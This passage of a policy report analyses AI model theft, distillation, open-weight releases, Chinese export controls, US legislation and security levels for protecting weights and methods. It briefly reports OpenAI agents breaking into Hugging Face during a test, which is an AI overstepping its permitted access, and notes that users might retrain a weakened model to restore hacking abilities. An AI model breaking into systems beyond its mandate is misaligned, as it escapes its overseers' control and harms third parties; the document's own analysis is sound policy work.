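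ByteDance and Moonshot don't fit the theory well. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed although it isn't the leading Chinese developer in any of the comparisons above, while Moonshot publishes its weights even though it has the best open-weight model. Mistral has long published some models and kept others closed, releasing Mixtral but not the model that leaked as Miqu. A company's closeness to the frontier therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it publishes its weights.

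Some developers weaken a model and release it instead of withholding it. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before release. In the formula, such a release counts as an equivalent for most work but not for hacking, so r depends on the capability in question. Users might restore some of those hacking abilities through further training.

### Beijing's position

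In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended with a warning about losing control of it. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. He therefore disagrees with some commentators who concluded from the speech that Beijing had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

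China's Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits on overseas access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, a July Reuters report in Business Standard. The report cites three people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits discussed covered both closed and open-weight models. One said officials had also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence.

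On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters (weights)
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

The first condition would have little immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached two trillion parameters, but the next generation probably will reach that size. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. A company could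 stay under the limit by building a smaller model, though a good one might still rank in the top ten.

The draft leaves companies broad room to release open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, and *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, says that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourced technology. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. A plan to restrict open weights could therefore increase releases for a few months.

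Under the draft, companies need no licence to sell access from Chinese servers, but they do need one to put a covered model on servers abroad. The final rules could therefore push companies towards paid access if the automatic route is slow or uncertain. The final text will determine which transfers need approval (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

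In the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that AI companies can carry on their commercial work "as usual". Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration began, is stronger evidence of this.

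Webster thinks hacking is a more plausible reason for Beijing to become stricter than dissidents' use of open models. He doubts that Beijing fears the latter, because the state already controls the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. When he wrote in August, British and American evaluators had just found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at offensive hacking. In October the Commerce Ministry justified its draft by the risk that attackers would use AI against infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, which supports Webster's view.

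An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights did little to threaten China, because hardly anyone outside the United States could run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States had better models of its own. That argument weakens as Chinese models improve. If a stolen secret made a Chinese model the best in the world, publishing its weights would help the United States, and the ministry would have a strong reason to refuse.

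Chinese legal scholars have proposed a three-tier system in which developers would only have to register basic models, advanced models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would in principle stay closed. Under such rules, r would be high for a model several months behind the frontier and low for one that matched it.

### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3 also led to a debate in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. On 24 July, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter against restricting open weights (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according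 to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let companies and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves or depending on one supplier. It says competition lowers prices and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect. It calls on the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions". It describes distillation as a legitimate technique but advocates targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models.

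The letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also cites the risk of theft as a reason for openness, saying that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a thief who steals a closed model may keep it to himself, while a published model reaches every attacker who can run it. The letter's comparison with open-source software has a similar problem. Programmers can fix a flaw in a program and most users will install the update, but nobody can update a copy of a model that a criminal has altered.

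Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to publishing model weights. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) attributes the companies' positions largely to how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, whereas free models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI signed anyway, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions.

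### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. He added that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

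Amodei's second concern was misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights may make this worse. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

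Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter offers no evidence on biology to answer this concern. Amodei wants testing to settle how dangerous a model is, though it is easier to measure what a model does before release than to predict how attackers and defenders will adapt.

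Some critics thought he was worrying about the wrong models. The programmer antirez replied that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, because the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests a new model. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that month, which supports antirez's point about accidents but is weak evidence about deliberate misuse by people outside the laboratories.

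Astral Codex Ten took a position between the two camps. It predicted that governments would ban open weights after the first serious incident, and argued that safety advocates should not use political capital on a ban before then. An early test came in October, when the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot was still able to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro the next month, so it would take a worse incident to lead to a ban.

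### Would restrictions change r?

The United States has little direct control over whether a Chinese company publishes its model weights. Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect.

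A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would give Chinese developers less reason to publish them. It would remove one of Z.ai's main reasons for openness, which was to win American customers who distrust its paid service. But Chinese developers would still have customers elsewhere, and the models they have already published would stay online. The ban would also raise costs for American firms that build on these models. China's Ministry of Commerce cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged Washington not to cut off access.

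Compulsory testing would lower r only for models that fail, and only where a government enforces the result. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that a developer may publish a model once it has credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. With several followers near the frontier, the least cautious one determines what the public gets, which is why Amodei says testing would have to include China.

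Limits on chips and distillation reduce F instead, and they may already be having an effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but The Business Times reports that it may now appear in the first quarter of 2027 or later, partly because American companies have made distillation harder. Kimi K4 would be due in January on the usual six-month schedule, but a source estimated that it could slip to the middle of 2027 if Moonshot loses its access to chips abroad.

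A delay of five or six months would be about twice the time a rival saves by stealing six months of another laboratory's methods. The delay estimates come from anonymous sources describing unfinished models, so the real delays may be shorter. A company that falls further behind also has more reason to publish its weights, since it has less to sell. Chip controls could therefore both lower F and raise r.

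### What a leak does to the leaders' own choices

A leading company might publish more after losing a secret, because it has less left to protect. Suppose it earns $500 million a month from a model that nobody else can match, and expects to keep that lead for six months. Publishing the weights would cost it up to $3 billion. If a leak lets a rival match the model in two months, the cost falls to at most $1 billion, and attracting developers or hurting the rival may be worth that much.

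Theft gives the owner a reason to publish its weights only if the rival sells or publishes what it builds. A state that uses stolen weights in secret doesn't give the owner's customers another supplier, so the owner still has six months of sales to protect. Even a public leak may not persuade the owner to publish, because it can release its next model instead. Meta released Llama 2's weights openly soon after LLaMA leaked, but it had other reasons to do so.

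Fear of theft makes powerful open-weight releases less likely. It gives the leading American labs another reason to keep their methods and their models' reasoning private, which slows legal imitation and lowers F for every follower. A company that has spent heavily to protect its weights is also unlikely to give them away while they are valuable. As a compromise, OpenAI publishes smaller models such as GPT-oss-20b and keeps its best ones closed.

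Chinese officials seem to be reacting the same way now that their companies have secrets worth stealing. They discussed penalties for leaks and limits on open models at the same meetings, and ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The draft covers training methods and unfinished models as well as final weights.

For the American leaders, fear of theft probably has the stronger effect. Companies can act on that fear before anything happens, whereas a competitor must visibly catch up before a leak leaves them with less to lose from releasing weights. Neither effect has led OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to publish the weights of its best model.

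### Open models make stealing less worthwhile

Good open-weight models also reduce the incentive to steal closed ones. In the earlier example, a rival seven months behind the frontier steals a two-month-old model. The theft puts it five months ahead of its own best model, but only one month ahead of an open-weight model that is three months behind the frontier. Many criminals and companies would not risk prosecution for a one-month gain.

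States may still think a month is worth having, and a published model can't replace an unreleased one or a secret method. Open models therefore discourage the theft of ordinary released models much more than the thefts that worry governments most.

If followers stopped publishing their weights, powerful models would be harder to get legally and therefore more attractive to steal. Suppose new Chinese rules barred the open release of any model less than seven months behind the frontier. The rival in the example would again gain five months from the theft, and so would every other laboratory in its position.

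## Would stronger security preserve a lead, and at what cost?

Stronger security can protect a developer's lead, but it also slows the developer's own research. If a rival would otherwise save about 2.4 months by stealing six months' worth of algorithmic secrets, a year of strict security preserves the lead only if it slows the developer's overall progress by less than 20%. Protecting model weights slows research less than protecting secrets does, because researchers can work with a model without being able to copy it. Government measures in 2026 dealt mostly with distillation and chips, and did little about spies.

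### What the upper levels demand

To protect its secrets at level 3 of RAND's scale of protection, a developer screens new employees, carries out spot checks, and uses software that learns how each person normally works and flags unusual behaviour. It divides its network so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Researchers may not use their own laptops or plug in removable drives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to cause noticeable friction, but point out that defence contractors already work under similar ones.

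At level 4 the rules extend into employees' private lives. Staff who know important secrets need approval to travel abroad and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. Guards may search them as they leave. The most sensitive computing runs on networks with no outside connection, and staff discuss the most sensitive ideas only in soundproofed rooms. The company bans AI coding assistants that run on another firm's servers, although a frontier developer can use its own model.

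Level 5 adds isolated buildings, government-style security clearances and a ban on remote work. Some researchers might have to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country would see the most valuable secrets, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Toner warned senators against anti-immigrant measures and calls foreign nationals' contribution to American AI enormous. She also says state employment law may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to guard seriously against insiders.

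Dean's scenario allows about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from level 3 to level 5 with top-priority government help. The security professionals he polled leaned towards more than six months.

Algorithmic secrets take longer to secure than weights. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company cuts the number of employees with access to its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200 during 2027, and then to about 100. It can make such cuts only because AI does much of its research by then, and it still doesn't reach level 5 for secrets until 2028. Even 200 people may be too many. If each has a 1% chance of being a spy, which is Dean's peak rate, the chance that none is a spy is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. With 100 people, it is 37%.

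Followers trail the frontier by three to nine months, so a developer that waits for a theft before starting a twelve-month upgrade will finish too late to protect its lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start early on secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks if they might need the upper security levels.

### Dividing up what people know

Compartmentalization means dividing a company's secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to those the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it the main principle for protecting secrets. They illustrate it by describing what happens at each security level when a researcher asks about another team's training recipe.

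| Level | How the researcher gets her answer | What a thief inside her team's systems finds |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague posts the full recipe | The full recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary |
| 3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the actual techniques, and software logs the transfer | The summary, with a risk of setting off an alarm by asking for more |
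| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | The summary, in a copy that investigators can trace |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry a checked summary over by hand | The summary, and no digital route to the other team |

Dividing a company's secrets into compartments helps most against thieves who can carry out only one or two spying operations. Suppose each operation succeeds half the time. Against an undivided company, one operation has a 50% chance of getting everything. If the company splits its secrets equally between five compartments, one operation gets at most a fifth of them. A thief who attacks all five separately has only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting everything, but will still get half the secrets on average. Compartments also help when a method is useless without all its parts.

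Restricting access slows research much more when it protects algorithmic secrets than when it protects weights. Researchers can work on a model without a copy of its weights, but they have to know a method to improve it. A company that protects its methods has to restrict what its researchers learn and whom they talk to. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments are allowed to belong to only one of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Teams could also waste compute repeating an experiment that has already failed in another compartment.

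The experts consulted were sharply divided over measures that would hurt productivity. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense of strict security, though neither side denied the expense or the threat. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms justified their cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

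A company can set different security levels for its weights and its algorithmic secrets. For instance, it could protect the weights at level 4 and the secrets at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### When security pays for itself

Suppose security slows all of the leader's progress by a fraction *s* for a year, while the rival continues at full speed. The leader loses 12*s* months of its lead. If the security prevents a theft that would have saved the rival 2.4 months, it pays only when

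12*s* < 2.4, or *s* < 20%

The threshold is higher if security slows only the research on algorithms, not the growth of training runs. At the growth rates RAND cites, better methods account for about 41% of progress, so the leader loses 12 × 0.41 × *s*, or 4.9*s* months. Security then saves the leader more time than it loses as long as *s* is below about 50%. This threshold doesn't depend on the growth rates, because the leader gives up a fraction *s* of twelve months of research to protect six months of research.

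Both thresholds assume that theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it. If security instead cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, it protects an average of 0.96 months of the lead (0.4 × 2.4), and the thresholds fall to 8% and 20%.

Very strict security rules make more sense for a short critical period, such as the months when a company has an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research, than as a permanent way of working. A spy who keeps sending new methods brings the rival about two months closer, and that gain doesn't grow from year to year, but the time the leader loses to slower research does. If the rules slow all progress by 10%, the leader loses 1.2 months a year, so after 20 months the loss cancels the benefit of stopping the spy. If they slow only algorithmic research by 10%, this takes about four years.

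The calculation undervalues security if the rival learns from the leader's products, because the rival will then slow down when the leader does. If the rival slows by half as much as the leader, the thresholds double.

Protecting weights is easier to justify. In the earlier example, a rival gained between 0.8 and 2.2 months from using a stolen model as a research tool, and at most five months if it could also build on the model. Preventing one such theft a year would be worth slowing research by 7% to 18%, or by up to 42% in the five-month case. Keeping the weights from researchers probably slows them less than keeping ideas from them.

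Nobody has published a measurement of *s* for an AI company at any security level. Level 3 probably passes the test, since companies in other industries operate under similar rules. Protecting secrets at Level 5 would be hard to justify if the only benefit were months of lead.

Defences against distillation burden customers more than researchers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to also flag some legitimate customers. The benefit may still be large, since one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

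### Does a secure lead make AI safer?

A lead is useful only for what a developer does with it, and some people want to protect it so that the leading developer has time to be careful. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that keeping American technology from foreign companies would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. A developer six months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still be first, but a one-month lead is too short for that.

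But even if perfect security preserved the lead over China, an American company that paused for three months could lose its place to a domestic competitor. In April 2026, Meta was only about two months behind the other leading American companies. A company could also use the extra time to develop AI faster. Security can give companies time to be cautious, but something else, such as a law or an agreement between companies, has to ensure they use it that way.

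The case for keeping dangerous models from criminals doesn't depend on who wins the race. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that a stolen internal model could help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws, and that companies can't stop a state alone. Open-weight models will match many of a stolen model's capabilities within months, but defenders can use those months to repair the flaws that such a model would find.

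The opposite view is that better security could make the race more dangerous, because it increases the reward for coming first. A developer would gain little profit or military advantage from building a model that anyone could copy, but the winner might keep all the gains if nobody could copy it.

A standard model of a contest makes the point precisely. Two equal companies compete for a prize *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. A company that spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect

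*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

When the two companies choose their best responses to each other, each spends *V*/4. If theft would have taken half of the prize from the winner, perfect security doubles the prize and therefore doubles spending on the race.

Stopping theft adds less to the prize than this argument assumes, because a thief doesn't get the owner's data centres, customers or next model. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into companies that probably couldn't keep out a determined state, so they evidently don't expect theft to destroy most of the prize. Theft can also speed up a race. Dean expects that if China stole a leading American model, the smaller gap would intensify the competition.

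Weak security could discourage investment, though people disagree about whether that would be bad. A sponsor of a congressional bill said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome lower investment, but weak security would be a poor way to slow AI down because the thieves would have the models too.

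The concern about power is harder to answer, because strict security leaves a powerful model, and the knowledge of how to build it, with very few people. In Dean's scenario, about 100 employees know the latest methods, which leaves few insiders who could notice and object if their company were doing something dangerous.

Toner gives the best reply in her testimony. She argues that a company can keep its weights and training methods secret and still tell the government how capable its models are, what goals it trains them to pursue, why it thinks its precautions are sufficient, and how much of its research is now done by AI. These facts overlap very little with the trade secrets a rival wants. She also asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Her proposal would reduce the danger of secrecy, but it wouldn't stop one company or government from having a model that nobody else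 can match.

### What Washington has done

Most American measures against leaks in 2026 were about distillation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). He promised the government would share information about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS wanted specific ways to enforce this and a link to chip controls.

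The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the bill to identify and punish Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models' answers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how it would work:

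- Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the organisations responsible and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
- It would publish their names, and report to Congress every year for three years.
- Officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.
- The president could freeze their property, but would not have to.

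Just Security supports leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because the government could then offer not to impose them if a company stopped distilling. It also expects the reports to show how much individual Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, which isn't clear from the public record. Industry groups objected to the burden on cloud companies of screening their customers. Full sanctions would also create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on one laboratory may come too late, since other Chinese developers can learn from the open-weight models it has already published.

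By the autumn, the US government had threatened more than it had done. In July, American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that month that sanctions "will be on the table". Zhou found in mid-October that the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

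In mid-November Hansen urged Congress to pass the House bill, which it was still considering. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that recommended sharing more information about threats and penalizing those who extract capabilities illicitly.

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Issued in April | Distillation |
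| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April, not yet law | Distillation |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sent to a House committee in October | Distillation, through voluntary standards |
| China AI Power Report Act | Approved by a House committee in January, introduced in the Senate in August | All illicit acquisition of intellectual property, through yearly reports |
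| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November | Access to chips |
| Three chip bills | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill | Access to chips and chipmaking equipment |

The AI Cyber Defense Act would give the government's standards agency 180 days to begin working with companies to define distillation attacks and find ways to stop them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). The China AI Power Report Act, one of four bills described in The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, would give Congress better information about theft of every kind, but it wouldn't make any company harder to steal from.

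None of these measures would require a developer to protect its weights or methods from spies. Khanna's letters in the autumn only asked the companies for information. The Cipher Brief had proposed a more direct approach, in which one federal agency would be responsible for AI companies' security and intelligence services would brief the companies on planned attacks.

Companies are also wary of warning one another about attacks because they are unsure how antitrust law applies. Toner reports that their lawyers advise them to limit what they share. Just Security notes that American regulators used a public statement in 2014 to remove a similar worry about cybersecurity, and that Congress followed with a law in 2015. It recommends the same two steps for AI.

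Chip controls can protect a lead even after a leak, because a thief needs chips to use stolen methods. The November rule covers data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The three bills would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, track chips sent abroad and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text of the defence bill was not yet public on 4 December, so it was unclear whether Congress would add anything on distillation.

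At the growth rates RAND cites, halving a rival's compute sets it back about three months, slightly more than it would save by stealing six months of secrets. Limiting a rival's compute also doesn't slow the leader's researchers. The setback will shrink if Chinese chips improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.
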